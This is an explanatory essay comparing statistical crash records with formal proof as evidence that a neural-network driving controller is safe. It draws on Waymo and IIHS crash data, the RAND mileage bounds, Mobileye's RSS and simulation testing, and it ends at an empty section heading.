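# Proof and observed driving as evidence that a learned driving controller is safe

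## Inductive and deductive arguments for safety

A self-driving car needs software that turns sensor signals into steering, braking and acceleration. For about two decades, engineers mostly built that software from separate parts and wrote many of its rules by hand. In the past few years, several companies have started using a neural network for most or all of this work. A neural network is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a computer tunes until the function's outputs fit a set of examples. Driving software that gets its behaviour from such training is a *learned controller*.

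There are two main ways to argue that a learned controller is safe to put on public roads. *Inductive assurance* generalises from observed driving to future driving. *Deductive assurance* proves safety from stated rules and assumptions.

### What a learned controller is

The older design, as *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes it, is a pipeline of modules. Perception software finds cars, pedestrians and drivable areas in the sensor data. Prediction software forecasts how other road users will move over the next several seconds, planning software picks the car's path, and control software converts that path into steering, throttle and brake commands. Engineers often shorten the chain to sensing, planning and acting. Some modules may contain neural networks, but a person can read the data that passes between them. After a crash with a cyclist, an investigator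 can check whether the list of detected objects included the cyclist and, if so, how the planner handled it.

An end-to-end controller offers much less to inspect. It takes in camera images and a few other signals and outputs steering and acceleration, or a short path to follow, and training adjusts all of it at once. Nebot and Berrio Perez date the commercial turning point to 2024, when Tesla replaced thousands of lines of hand-written code with a single network. The boundary between the designs is blurry, though. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) treats "end-to-end" as an overloaded term, since many systems with that label keep plenty of internal structure and only train the parts together to improve the final driving.

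Most of these systems learn by imitating human drivers. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) describes a small one, with 68 million parameters, in unusual detail. Its inputs are two front-camera pictures taken a second apart, the car's speed and, optionally, points 40, 60 and 80 metres ahead on the intended route. The group trained it in under a day on about 1,800 hours of public driving data, using one machine with eight processors. In *DriveZero*, Wang (2026) instead trained a driving policy by reinforcement learning, through trial and reward in simulated traffic, without copying human trajectories.

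People mostly have to run a learned controller and observe it to find out what it does. KE:SAI published its code, but the code only specifies how to combine the inputs with the 68 million parameters. The car's behaviour depends on the values of those parameters, which nobody can read as driving rules. For example, researchers have seen since the early days of such systems that a network can learn to simply carry the car's present speed forward. This can work well in training because recorded driving is mostly steady, but the network will then brake too late when the car ahead slows down. No line of code contains this behaviour. A similar shortcut leads networks to steer towards a route point even when the point lies off the road. KE:SAI countered both by withholding the speed and the route points until later stages of training, a method that came out of more than 50 experiments.

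### The argument from observed driving

Watching on a large scale gives the inductive argument. In steps:

1. In *n* miles of observed driving, the controller had no more than *k* crashes.
2. The miles to come will resemble the observed miles in everything that affects the chance of a crash.
3. So the controller's crash rate in the miles to come will very probably stay below a limit that depends on *k* and *n*.

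Company and police records can establish how many crashes a learned controller has had, but not that its future driving will resemble its past driving. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, recalls Bertrand Russell's chicken, which a man feeds every day of its life and then kills. More days of feeding would not have helped the chicken predict this, since those days would also have been in the past. Paulson points out that people have better grounds for expecting the sunrise, because a theory of the cosmos explains past sunrises and also predicts eclipses. Nobody has a comparable theory of why a given network drives as it does, so an inductive argument for a learned controller's safety relies more heavily on the assumption that the future will resemble the past.

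The inference from past driving to future safety can fail in ordinary ways. The operator may open a service in a city with snow, the developer may retrain the network so that the old miles describe different software, or the record may come mostly from quiet streets. The inference can also fail less visibly, because two street scenes that look the same to a person may differ, for a network, in something that nobody thought to vary. Paulson writes that an experienced motorist can drive a car for a short while and guess how it will manage a steep climb or a dirt road. That kind of guess doesn't work for software, which is more like a car that drives beautifully but might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it.

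### The argument from proof

The deductive argument has a different shape:

1. If assumptions A hold and the controller satisfies condition C, then S holds.
2. Assumptions A hold on the roads where the car drives.
3. The controller in the car satisfies C.
4. So S holds.

Here S is the *specification*, the precise statement to be proved, such as "the car never hits the car ahead". Each *assumption* in A is a statement about the road, the car or other road users, and together the assumptions form the proof's *world model*. The opening "if … then" statement is the theorem.

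In a simple example, two cars travel in line at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). Let A be the assumption that the front car never brakes harder than 8 m/s² and that the road gives the rear car enough grip to brake at 5 m/s². Let C be the claim that the controller keeps a gap of more than 35 metres and, within one second of the front car starting to brake, brakes at 5 m/s² until the car stops. The front car needs at least 25 metres to stop. The rear car travels at most 60 metres, 20 before it brakes and 40 while braking. The gap and the front car's stopping distance add up to more than 60 metres, so the rear car stops before reaching the front car, and S follows. The calculation uses no driving records and covers every pattern of braking that A allows, including patterns no one has recorded.

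Logicians call an argument *valid* if its conclusion cannot be false while its premises are true, and *sound* if it is valid and its premises are true. The inductive argument is not meant to be valid, since true premises only make its conclusion probable. The deductive argument is valid whatever happens on the road, and a computer can check the theorem's proof step by step. It is sound only if its premises are also true of the real road and the real car.

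### Three places where a valid proof can fail

**A may not hold on the road.** Suppose the front car hits a stationary lorry and stops almost on the spot, in a shorter distance than any brakes could achieve. The rear car fully obeys C and still hits the front car at about 57 km/h. An event like this, which the world model rules out, is an *assumption violation*.

The running system may not satisfy C. A network that has learned to keep its current speed will not brake within the second that C allows. Even if the theorem is about the controller's exact program, the car runs a translated version of it on a physical chip, using images from a camera that may be dirty.

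**S may not capture what people mean by safe.** A controller that never hits the car ahead could still hit a pedestrian. The Boeing 737 MAX had a similar gap in its requirements. Boeing added a function that pushed the aircraft's nose down in certain rare manoeuvres, and later let a single sensor trigger it. In two fatal crashes, a faulty sensor seems to have triggered it soon after take-off. According to an analysis from SRI International, a Californian research institute, the software met its requirements, as far as anyone knows. Proving that it did would not have prevented the crashes.

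The same gaps occur in engineering well beyond cars. Rushby (2017), in *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, lists four claims that people need to believe about a system before they trust it: that the requirements match what the customer intends, that the assumptions describe the world correctly, that the specification meets the requirements, and that the implementation meets the specification. His requirements correspond to S here, and his specification to C. Formal proof can help show that C meets S and that the implementation meets C, because each step compares one document with another. A customer's intention and a road are not documents, so Rushby asks for a different kind of evidence about them.

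### Fetzer's objection and the reply

Computer scientists were debating whether a proof can guarantee how a machine behaves long before anyone tried to prove a car safe. Confidence in program verification, proving that programs do what they should, came largely from C. A. R. Hoare, who held that people can in principle work out all the consequences of running a program from its text by deduction alone. The philosopher James Fetzer disputed this in *Program verification* (1988). He argued that a proof can settle what an algorithm does because an algorithm is a logical structure, but that a program running on a computer is part of a physical system of causes and effects, which people can know only through experience and therefore with uncertainty. In his view, a proof applies only to the abstract model. He concluded that verification, as a completely reliable method for guaranteeing performance,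 was "not even a theoretical possibility".

Fetzer's argument drew angry letters and some good replies, which the logician Jon Barwise reviewed a year later in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*. He reports that three verification researchers, Bevier, Smith and Young, answered that if no theorem could apply to a logic gate because the gate is physical, then no mathematical model could apply to anything real, and physics would be impossible. Barwise accepts Fetzer's distinction between a model and the thing it models but rejects his pessimism. Every result in applied mathematics is conditional on the model fitting the thing, and although usually nobody can prove the fit, people can have good evidence for it. He calls treating the model as the thing itself the Fallacy of Identification.

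This verdict on Fetzer seems right, and later experience supports it. Paulson finds Fetzer's objection effective only against someone who thinks that verification makes testing unnecessary. The developers of seL4, an operating-system kernel with a full formal proof, still test the code that the proof assumes is correct, the configurations it does not cover, the timing, and whether the kernel's interface is the one they intended. Paulson reads the evidence as suggesting that bugs do not turn up in the verified code itself.

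For driving, though, the more important part of Barwise's essay is a worry that Fetzer hardly raised. Computers are fairly easy to model because people built them and understand them, but the surroundings in which they have to work are much harder to model. Barwise observes that many so-called bugs arise because the designers failed to foresee a situation in which someone would use the program, rather than from programming errors. Compared with modelling the people who use a system, he writes, "modeling the computer, or the solar system, is a piece of cake". Barwise accidentally illustrated the problem by leaving out a crucial phrase when he quoted Hoare, as Richard Dudley, a mathematician at MIT, wrote in to point out. Hoare had claimed that deduction reveals what a program will do "in any given environment". A car's environment includes many other drivers, and a proof has to be given some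 description of them.

### "Naive at best"

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), three researchers at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance technology, argued for using proof rather than driving records as evidence of safety. They proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formal driving rules, with a proof that a car obeying them does not cause crashes if the proof's assumptions hold. They called attempts to guarantee safety by accumulating mileage "naive at best".

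"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" gives three reasons against relying on miles driven as evidence of safety. The first is the number of miles required. The paper aims for a fatality rate a thousand times lower than that of human drivers, which would take billions of miles to demonstrate. The second is that the count must start again after any change to the planning software. The third is that a system developed from data provides no explanation after it has killed someone. These reasons are not equally strong. The first depends on the target, and a company that claims only to match human drivers needs far fewer miles. The second is harder to overcome, because a developer who believes that last week's change was harmless needs some basis for that belief other than the old miles. The third is an objection to learned controllers, and would stand even if enough miles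 had been driven.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also relied on induction. Their proof covers planning. For sensing, which includes detecting other vehicles, they relied on redundant sensors and checks against roughly 100,000 hours of recorded driving. They set aside hardware faults and software bugs, which existing car-industry standards address, to ask whether a car makes safe decisions when everything in it works. They pointed out that a fault-free car can still crash if its logic is bad.

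### Operating domain and safety case

Both arguments must be made for a specific *operating domain*, the set of roads, weather, speeds and times for which a system has approval (engineers often say "operational design domain"). In Austin, Texas, for example, Waymo began its driverless taxi service inside a fixed area and enlarged it as operating data came in, according to Nebot and Berrio Perez. The inductive argument requires future miles in the domain to resemble the observed ones, and the deductive argument requires A to be true on the domain's roads. A narrow domain makes either argument easier to defend, but the car can go to fewer places.

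A *safety case* brings the evidence together in a structured written argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Rushby requires its writers to have considered everything that could go wrong so thoroughly that no new information would change the verdict.

On June 24, 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems and built it around a safety case (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The legal text is still pending, and countries have six months from late July to object (United Nations, 2026). Manufacturers will have to show that their system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The rules prescribe no fixed test procedures for showing this (Inside Global Tech, *UN regulation and GTR on automated driving systems current state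 of play*, 2026), so a manufacturer could offer a driving record, a proof, or a mixture of the two.

In *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020) ask that a safety case support approval at launch and also address whether the system will stay trustworthy as its surroundings change and its parts fail. They also warn that some learned components, such as vision, may be impossible to verify against the properties that matter for safety. A proof about braking distances can start from the assumption that there is a car 35 metres ahead, but nobody has a formula that defines which arrangements of pixels show a car.

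## Crash records and how much driving a claim needs

Crashes can be counted without such a formula. If a controller fails to recognise a lorry and drives into it, the crash is recorded whichever part of the software went wrong. But serious crashes are rare even for ordinary drivers, so a few million miles without one may be only weak evidence that the controller is safe. The number of miles a company needs depends on what it wants to claim.

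### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a controller has the same small chance *p* of crashing in every mile, independently of what happens in other miles. Its chance of driving *n* miles without a crash is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or very nearly e⁻ᵖⁿ. When *pn* = 3, that chance is about 5%, so a controller with a crash rate of 3/*n* or worse has at most about a 5% chance of driving *n* miles without a crash. After *n* miles without a crash, we can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/*n*. Claiming with the same confidence that the rate is below *p* takes about 3/*p* miles without a crash.

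*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study by Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, applied this calculation to deaths. It used a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, an article about the study. Three divided by that rate is 275 million miles, which would take a hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph about twelve and a half years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before a company put its cars on sale.

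The 275 million miles is a minimum because it assumes no deaths, and a good controller could easily have one. A controller exactly as safe as the average driver has only a 5% chance of driving that far without a death. One that is twice as safe has a 22% chance, and one that is ten times as safe still has about a one-in-four chance of at least one death. After one death, the company needs 435 million miles in total to support the same claim, and after two it needs 578 million. Bayesian methods can lower these figures by also using evidence from before the driving began.

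Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved (Lemma 1) that if an event, such as a fatal crash, has probability *p* (below 0.1) in each hour of driving, someone who watches 1/*p* independent hours will see no such event with probability at least e⁻², about 14%. This follows because 1 − *p* is at least e⁻²ᵖ, so (1 − *p*) raised to the power 1/*p* is at least e⁻². For very small *p*, the probability is nearer 37%. A tester with only 1/*p* hours will therefore quite often be unable to tell a controller with this crash rate from one that never crashes.

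"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" puts the human rate at one fatality per million hours of driving and sets a target of one per billion for automated cars. At an average of 30 mph, a billion hours is 30 billion miles. By the zero-failure bound, showing with 95% confidence that a car meets the target takes three times as much driving, or 90 billion miles without a fatality. The paper's human rate is rather high, since RAND's figure works out at about one death per three million hours at the same speed.

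### Waymo's record

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, has the only public record long enough to compare with these numbers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, reports in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage and other companies do not, so nobody outside those companies can work out their crash rates. The Chinese service Apollo Go has announced more than 118 million driverless miles, but China's government releases no crash data, according to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026).

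Through June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles: 92 million in Phoenix, 82 million around San Francisco, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta. The company counts 82% fewer crashes with any injury, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or a death, than for average human drivers covering the same distance in the same places. Its count includes crashes regardless of fault.

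The accuracy of the 95% figure depends on the estimate of how human drivers would have done. Waymo's researchers base that estimate on police crash records and official estimates of miles driven in the counties where the service runs. They include only passenger vehicles and leave out freeways, where Waymo has so far driven little. They count crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, each driver has had one crash in 100 miles, but counting crashes would give one in 200 miles. The researchers also weight the human figures towards the districts where Waymo drives most, because some districts are more dangerous than others. For crashes with any injury, they adjust for the 32% that, by a federal estimate, are never reported to the police. They make no such adjustment for serious injuries, which if anything makes human drivers look safer than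 they are.

Waymo reports 55 fewer serious crashes than expected, a 94.8% reduction. That implies 58 expected crashes and three actual ones. Based on the city rates, two of the three happened in San Francisco and one in Phoenix.

Three is a small number, and luck could easily have made it one or five. An exact 95% Poisson interval, which applies to counts of rare, independent events, puts the true average between 0.6 and 8.8. If the average were 8.8, a count of three or fewer would have a 2.5% chance, and if it were 0.6, a count of three or more would have the same chance. Dividing these limits by 58 puts Waymo's true rate between 1% and 15% of the human rate, or 85% to 99% fewer serious crashes, ignoring any error in the 58 itself.

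Three crashes are enough to show that Waymo's cars do better than average human drivers, who would have had 58. If the cars crashed as often as those drivers, the chance of three or fewer crashes would be about two in 10²¹. The human rate is 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, so by the zero-failure bound, 14 million miles without a serious crash would have been enough to show an improvement. Small improvements take much more driving to show. A controller with 10% fewer serious crashes than human drivers would need around 1.8 billion miles for an even chance of a statistically clear result.

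The statistics hardly depend on how small Waymo's mileage is relative to the trillions of miles that Americans drive each year. When Waymo repeated one of its comparisons with different amounts of human driving in the benchmark, the interval hardly changed above 100 million human miles.

The count of three could still change. Waymo classes a crash as serious only when the police report codes someone as incapacitated or killed, and marks the case "unknown" if it cannot get the report in time. In June 2026 an SUV ran at high speed into a Waymo waiting at a red light in Scottsdale, Arizona. An ambulance took the SUV's driver to hospital with serious injuries, according to Waymo's report, reproduced in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*. Whether that crash is added to the three depends on how the police coded the driver's injuries. In late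 July, after the record closed, a car in Los Angeles hit a pedestrian, swerved into the opposite lane and struck a Waymo, according to the company's account in ABC7 San Francisco's *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California* (2026). The record included no serious crashes in Los Angeles. Even if the count doubled to six, Waymo would still have about 90% fewer serious crashes than expected.

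At the end of 2025, after 170.7 million miles, Waymo reported 35 fewer serious crashes than average drivers would have had, a 92% reduction. That again implies three serious crashes, so Waymo added none over the next 100 million miles, in which average drivers would have had about 20. Slow police reports may explain part of this, and so may luck, since Waymo would have expected only one or two at its earlier rate.

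### The insurers' count

In July 2026, three IIHS researchers published their own crash count in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), though they still had to use Waymo's mileage. They used crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024, which operators of self-driving cars must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator. During that period, operators had to report even minor scrapes that a private driver would not mention. The researchers therefore read the descriptions of 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police if the car had not had expensive sensors or a well-known name. They accepted an answer if at least two of the three agreed on it, and otherwise settled the case by discussion. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 crashes, of which 64 involved a Waymo with no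 human driver.

Those 64 crashes happened over about 50 million miles, a rate of 1.28 per million. Human drivers in the same four urban areas, again excluding freeways, had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval from 60% to 75%. For crashes with injuries it was 81% lower, close to the company's own figure of 82%. Waymo's cars rear-ended other cars 91% less often than human drivers did. They were also rear-ended 40% less often, though that difference could be due to chance.

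Teoh and colleagues acknowledge that judging a crash from a short, partly redacted description is subjective. They chose to err against Waymo by counting every "maybe" as a "yes".

The results vary by city. Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, but that figure is based on only two crashes. The San Francisco result deserves more attention because Waymo had 25 crashes there. The exact confidence interval for that count runs from a 4% reduction to a 58% reduction.

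Much of the weakness may come from comparing different areas. In those years Waymo drove roughly within San Francisco, while the human figure covers the whole urban area, including Oakland. Without the allowance for unreported crashes, Waymo's human benchmark for injury crashes is about 1.3 per million miles in Phoenix and about 4.6 in San Francisco. The IIHS figures are 1.33 and 1.27. Waymo's benchmark probably matches the streets its cars use more closely, but the company chose it, and a critic could reasonably ask how the results would change without it.

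The result for serious-injury crashes changes little. San Francisco accounts for about 33 of the 58 expected crashes. Reducing that number to account for the gap between the two benchmarks leaves about 34 expected crashes across all five cities. Three were observed, which is still 91% fewer. Excluding San Francisco leaves 25 expected crashes and one observed.

Both counts compare Waymo with the average driver, and that average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues note that beating this average doesn't by itself make a service safe. The new United Nations rules set a stricter standard, which is to match a competent and careful driver. In other research, Waymo has compared its software with a model of an alert, sober driver, but nobody can compute a crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

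Empty cars also lower Waymo's injury figures because they have no occupants to injure, and 31 of the 64 Waymos in the IIHS count were empty. Waymo replies that its injury figures include people outside the car, and that crashes in which any airbag fired, a measure that empty seats do not affect, are also down by 82%. This seems to answer the claim that empty cars explain most of the improvement. The journalist Kelsey Piper (2026) argues in The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* that many flaws in the data make Waymo look worse, because people report minor crashes more reliably when one of the cars is a Waymo.

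### Deaths

It is much less clear how Waymo compares with human drivers on fatal crashes. *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) reported two in the company's first 127 million miles and said Waymo was not directly responsible for either. In January 2025 a Tesla going about 95 mph ran into several stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo at a red light, and a 27-year-old man died, according to the website Humanoid Liability. In September 2025 a motorcyclist hit a Waymo from behind as it was pulling into a parking lot. The impact threw the rider in front of another car, and the rider died in hospital, Understanding AI reported.

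Waymo does not publish a separate count of fatal crashes, but its "serious injury or worse" category includes deaths and contained three crashes through June 2026. Both known fatal crashes appear to fit the category's definition. If both are in the count, Waymo had two or three fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles, excluding any without a police report.

Matthew Raifman, a road-safety researcher at Berkeley, calculated for Zipper that two deaths in Waymo's 127 million miles is one per 64 million, which is worse than the American average of one per 80 million. Two deaths are too few to support that comparison, since average drivers would have had between one and two over the same distance. The two rates also count deaths differently. When a fatal crash involves several vehicles, the national rate counts the death once and divides it by the miles all vehicles drive, while Waymo's rate counts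 the whole death against Waymo's miles alone.

A fairer benchmark is the number of vehicles in fatal crashes per mile driven. In the human data that Teoh and colleagues collected, 4,895 vehicles were in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or one per 45 million miles. At that rate, average drivers would have had six in 271.3 million miles, while Waymo had two or three. That is encouraging but inconclusive, because drivers with the average human rate would have three or fewer about 15% of the time by chance.

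Waymo's director of safety research, Trent Victor, agrees that the company has not driven enough to draw conclusions about fatal crashes alone. Phil Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, estimates that about 2 billion miles would be enough for a clear comparison. Piper is more confident. According to AGI Friday's *Tesla Robotaxis vs Human Drivers (and Waymos and Zooxes)*, her lower bound is 3.2 times fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. She must be using more than the raw count of fatal crashes, which does not yet rule out equal rates for Waymo and human drivers.

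The pattern for serious injuries also might not hold for deaths. Henry Liu, an engineering professor who leads the University of Michigan's transport centre, suggested to Zipper that robotaxi riders may be less likely to wear seat belts and so more likely to die in a given crash. In the IIHS count, five of the 33 occupied Waymos had at least one rider without a belt.

The target that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues set would take much more driving to demonstrate. At 30 mph, 271.3 million miles is about 9 million hours, less than a hundredth of a billion hours. A record of that length with no deaths would show only that the rate was below one per three million hours, which is roughly RAND's figure for human drivers.

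### New software and old miles

All these calculations assume that the controller has a single crash rate, but Waymo's 271.3 million miles combine years of driving with different software and hardware. If Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues are right, the count of miles must restart after every change to the planning code. Koopman told Zipper that companies should "reset the odometer" after major updates, since a bad release could make the cars deadly by "next Tuesday". Liu doubts that it is fair to compare a single record covering versions 1.0 to 3.0 with the record of human drivers.

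Waymo answers that pooling is normal in vehicle-safety research. Studies of automatic emergency braking, for example, often combine systems from several manufacturers. It adds that splitting the miles would weaken the statistics, and that recent miles make up a growing share of the total. Waymo relies on tests before release, not the public record, to decide whether a new version is ready. These are good reasons to pool miles when measuring what Waymo's cars have done so far, but pooling doesn't answer Koopman's question about the next version.

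Resetting the mileage count for a new version would cause only a short delay, at least for some claims. In the first half of 2026 Waymo's cars drove about 100 million miles, or 17 million a month. The table applies the zero-failure bound to a new version that starts from zero miles and drives at that pace. "Clean" means free of the kind of crash in the claim.

| Claim about the new version | Clean miles needed | Time at the 2026 pace |
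|---|---|---|
| Fewer injury crashes than human drivers | 0.8 million | 1 to 2 days |
| Fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers | 14 million | under 4 weeks |
| Fewer fatal crashes than human drivers | 136 million | 8 months |
| Less than one fatal crash per billion hours | 90 billion | about 450 years |

With this many cars, a company could find out within a month whether a new version has fewer serious crashes than human drivers, but only by releasing it and making the people on the road part of the experiment. For fatal crashes, the company would probably not know until after the version had gone out of use.

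The pooled record supports a claim about how Waymo releases software, because the crash rate has stayed low through many changes to its cars. Teoh and colleagues cite earlier studies that found crash rates 64% and 55% below those of human drivers, and conclude that Waymo has stayed as safe while the technology changed. But the sample size for that inference is the number of major releases, which is far smaller than the number of miles.

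A crash record may also cover a period when the software was flawed. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its cars because they had repeatedly driven past stopped school buses. Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, suggested that a flawed update could be responsible. Waymo declined to address that possibility directly, but Victor said every major update goes through rigorous testing and review.

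Waymo's cars can ask remote staff for help in confusing situations, and Cummings also argues that a company can't claim its car is safe without describing this "human babysitting". Waymo answers that an outside auditor, TÜV SÜD, found its remote assistance in line with industry practice. That finding is about the quality of the help, and nobody outside the company knows how many crashes the help prevents. The crash record is therefore evidence about the cars and remote staff together, and it may not hold for a service with fewer staff per car.

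### Roads and weather outside the record

None of Waymo's five cities gets much snow, so the record includes almost no driving in snow. The comparison also leaves out freeways. Liu objects that the cars have mostly used streets with limits of 35 mph or less, while people also drive on much faster roads. The IIHS crash data fit this description. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened where the limit was 25 mph or lower, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Only two of the 64 Waymo crashes were on wet roads.

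Waymo responds that its human benchmark has the same gaps as its own driving data, since it comes from the same counties and also excludes freeways. The match isn't perfect, because Waymo has no data on human mileage by time of day, and crash rates are higher late at night. But it is close enough to defend the claim that Waymo's cars crash less than human drivers where they drive. The comparison gives no information about a snowy freeway, because neither side includes driving in snow. A developer can simulate driving in snow, but simulated miles are a different kind of evidence.

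Waymo's expansion into several cities provides some evidence about how its safety record carries over to new places. In Atlanta, the newest city in the figures, Waymo had about seven crashes with injuries over 8.6 million miles, where average drivers would have had about 56. It had no serious crashes there, but that is much weaker evidence because average drivers would have had only about two. The low crash rate has therefore carried over to another warm American city, which makes it more reasonable to expect the same in the next one, but it is little evidence about driving in Minneapolis in January.

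A car can also leave its operating domain by accident. Understanding AI reports that on a rainy Saturday in October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that was not qualified for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge. It stopped in the right-hand lane, just past an entrance ramp with no shoulder. Four vehicles got around it, but after two minutes and 18 seconds, an SUV trying to do the same hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two of the people in the truck complained of back pain.

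Waymo's counting rules exclude this crash from the comparison because nothing touched the Waymo. Police records of human crashes also omit vehicles that were not hit, so counting such cases for Waymo alone would be unfair. But the rule also leaves out a kind of harm that cautious driverless cars may be especially prone to. The journalist read Waymo's reports on 78 crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag between August 2025 and March 2026. In 48 of them, another vehicle had hit the Waymo from behind. When a Waymo did seem to have contributed to a crash, it had usually stopped in the wrong place or for too long.

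### Failures without a crash

The school buses show that crash counts also miss dangerous driving that doesn't end in a crash. Passing a stopped school bus is dangerous whether or not a child steps out, but it enters the crash record only if the car hits someone. If, purely for illustration, one such pass in 10,000 injured a child, Waymo's cars could make thousands of them before the crash figures changed. Zipper lists driving into floodwater among the mistakes that self-driving cars make and people would not, along with driving through an active crime scene where police had their guns drawn. A car that gets stuck in water without hitting anything or hurting anyone appears in none of Waymo's published categories.

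Yarin and Anand, who both worked on safety at the ride-hailing company Lyft, extend the point to riders in *Why Crash Rate Only Tells Half of the AV Safety Story* (2026). They argue that a ride can go badly wrong without the car hitting anything.

Piper replies that self-driving cars sometimes do dangerous things that a person would not, but also do safe things that a person would not, and that the sensible question is which happens more often. She finds that Waymo's cars put people in harm's way roughly 80% to 90% less often than human drivers do, across a wide range of measures. If incidents involving floodwater and school buses were hurting many people, those injuries would appear in the figures.

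This is a strong reply to anyone who cites such incidents as proof that Waymo's cars are more dangerous than human drivers. It is weaker evidence about future driving. An average over 271 million miles reflects the mix of situations in those miles. A failure that does harm only in a rare situation can have little effect on that average until the situation becomes more common, for instance because the company expands into a city where streets often flood.

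Koopman describes the debate's "central tension point" as being between possible statistical gains and specific unsafe behaviours, such as putting schoolchildren in danger. In January 2026, for example, a Waymo hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica during the morning drop-off. Waymo said that the car braked from 17 to 6 mph before the impact, faster than a human driver could have, and that the child's injuries were minor. In crash records, this counts as one more minor injury. NHTSA (2026) opened an investigation and noted that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. A careful driver might have been going more slowly to begin with in those conditions.

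Shared software causes a further statistical problem. The zero-failure bound and the Poisson interval both treat crashes as independent. That is roughly true of a million human drivers, but Waymo's cars run copies of the same controller and can make the same mistake at the same time. On December 20, 2025, a power cut darkened San Francisco's traffic lights, and many Waymos stopped and blocked major intersections. In Wuhan in April 2026, Apollo Go's cars stopped across the city, some of them on freeways, and several crashes seem to have followed. When failures cluster, many can occur in one afternoon after a long clean record, and an interval that assumes independence is too narrow. The size of the error depends on how often such events occur, and there have been too few so far to estimate it.

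People found the school-bus problem without waiting for a child to be hurt, because the law specifies what a car must do near a stopped school bus and anyone watching can see whether it does. Each stopped school bus that a Waymo meets is therefore a test with a clear result. These tests require someone to write the rule first, but they accumulate much faster than injuries do.

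## Simulation and scenario tests

Simulation can produce evidence even faster, and without putting anyone at risk. A computer moves virtual cars and pedestrians around a virtual road while the real driving software responds to them. A developer can run thousands of simulations at once, and can replay the same near miss with the old and new versions of the software before using the new one on public roads. If simulated miles were as good evidence as real ones, restarting the mileage count after every update would hardly matter, because developers could quickly redo the miles.

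### Making danger common and correcting for it

Most simulated driving is uninformative because virtual drivers who behave like real ones rarely cause a crash. To address this, testers use *importance sampling*, in which they make dangerous events more common in the test and give each resulting crash a smaller weight.

Suppose that in normal traffic a neighbouring car cuts in dangerously once in 100,000 encounters, and the controller crashes in a tenth of those cases, or once per million encounters. If the virtual drivers cut in dangerously once in 100 encounters instead, the controller will crash about once every 1,000 encounters. Each crash then counts as a thousandth of a crash, because dangerous cut-ins are 1,000 times as common as in normal traffic. The estimate is still one crash per million encounters, but it takes only 10,000 encounters to observe about ten crashes, compared with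 ten million in normal traffic.

Let *x* be everything that other road users do in one test, *P*(*x*) its probability in normal traffic and *q*(*x*) its probability in the test traffic. Each crash counts as *P*(*x*)/*q*(*x*), and the total divided by the number of tests estimates the crash rate in normal traffic. The estimate is right on average as long as *q*(*x*) is above zero for every *x* that can happen in normal traffic and end in a crash.

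In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues got this to work in traffic with many cars. This is hard because every car makes a choice every tenth of a second, and multiplying so many ratios together can give a few tests enormous weights and the rest almost none. They changed the behavior of only the virtual car most likely to cause a crash, and only at dangerous moments. A neural network set the probability that this car would do something hostile, such as cutting in. They trained the network without the uneventful moments, which made up more than 99% of the time steps.

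On a simulated two-lane highway, with 400 metres of driving per test, the group needed about 91,000 tests (roughly 23,000 miles) to estimate the crash rate to within 30%. Normal simulated traffic would have taken 190 million tests (47 million miles). Crashes were about 20,000 times as common in the test traffic, but the number of tests fell only about 2,100-fold, because the crashes had uneven weights, which made the average less precise. The group then drove a real Lincoln among virtual cars on two test tracks. The Lincoln ran Autoware, an open-source driving program, which received the virtual cars' positions as if the cars were real. The group needed 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, while normal traffic would have taken more than 20 million on each.

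These savings are relative to testing in normal simulated traffic, not on real roads. Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased because, on average, the estimates match those the same simulator would give without the acceleration. If real drivers cut in dangerously twice as often as the simulated ones, the estimate for those crashes will be half what it should be, regardless of the number of tests. The group also varied only the road layout and the movements of other vehicles, so their result doesn't cover rain or a dirty camera.

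### More realistic virtual drivers

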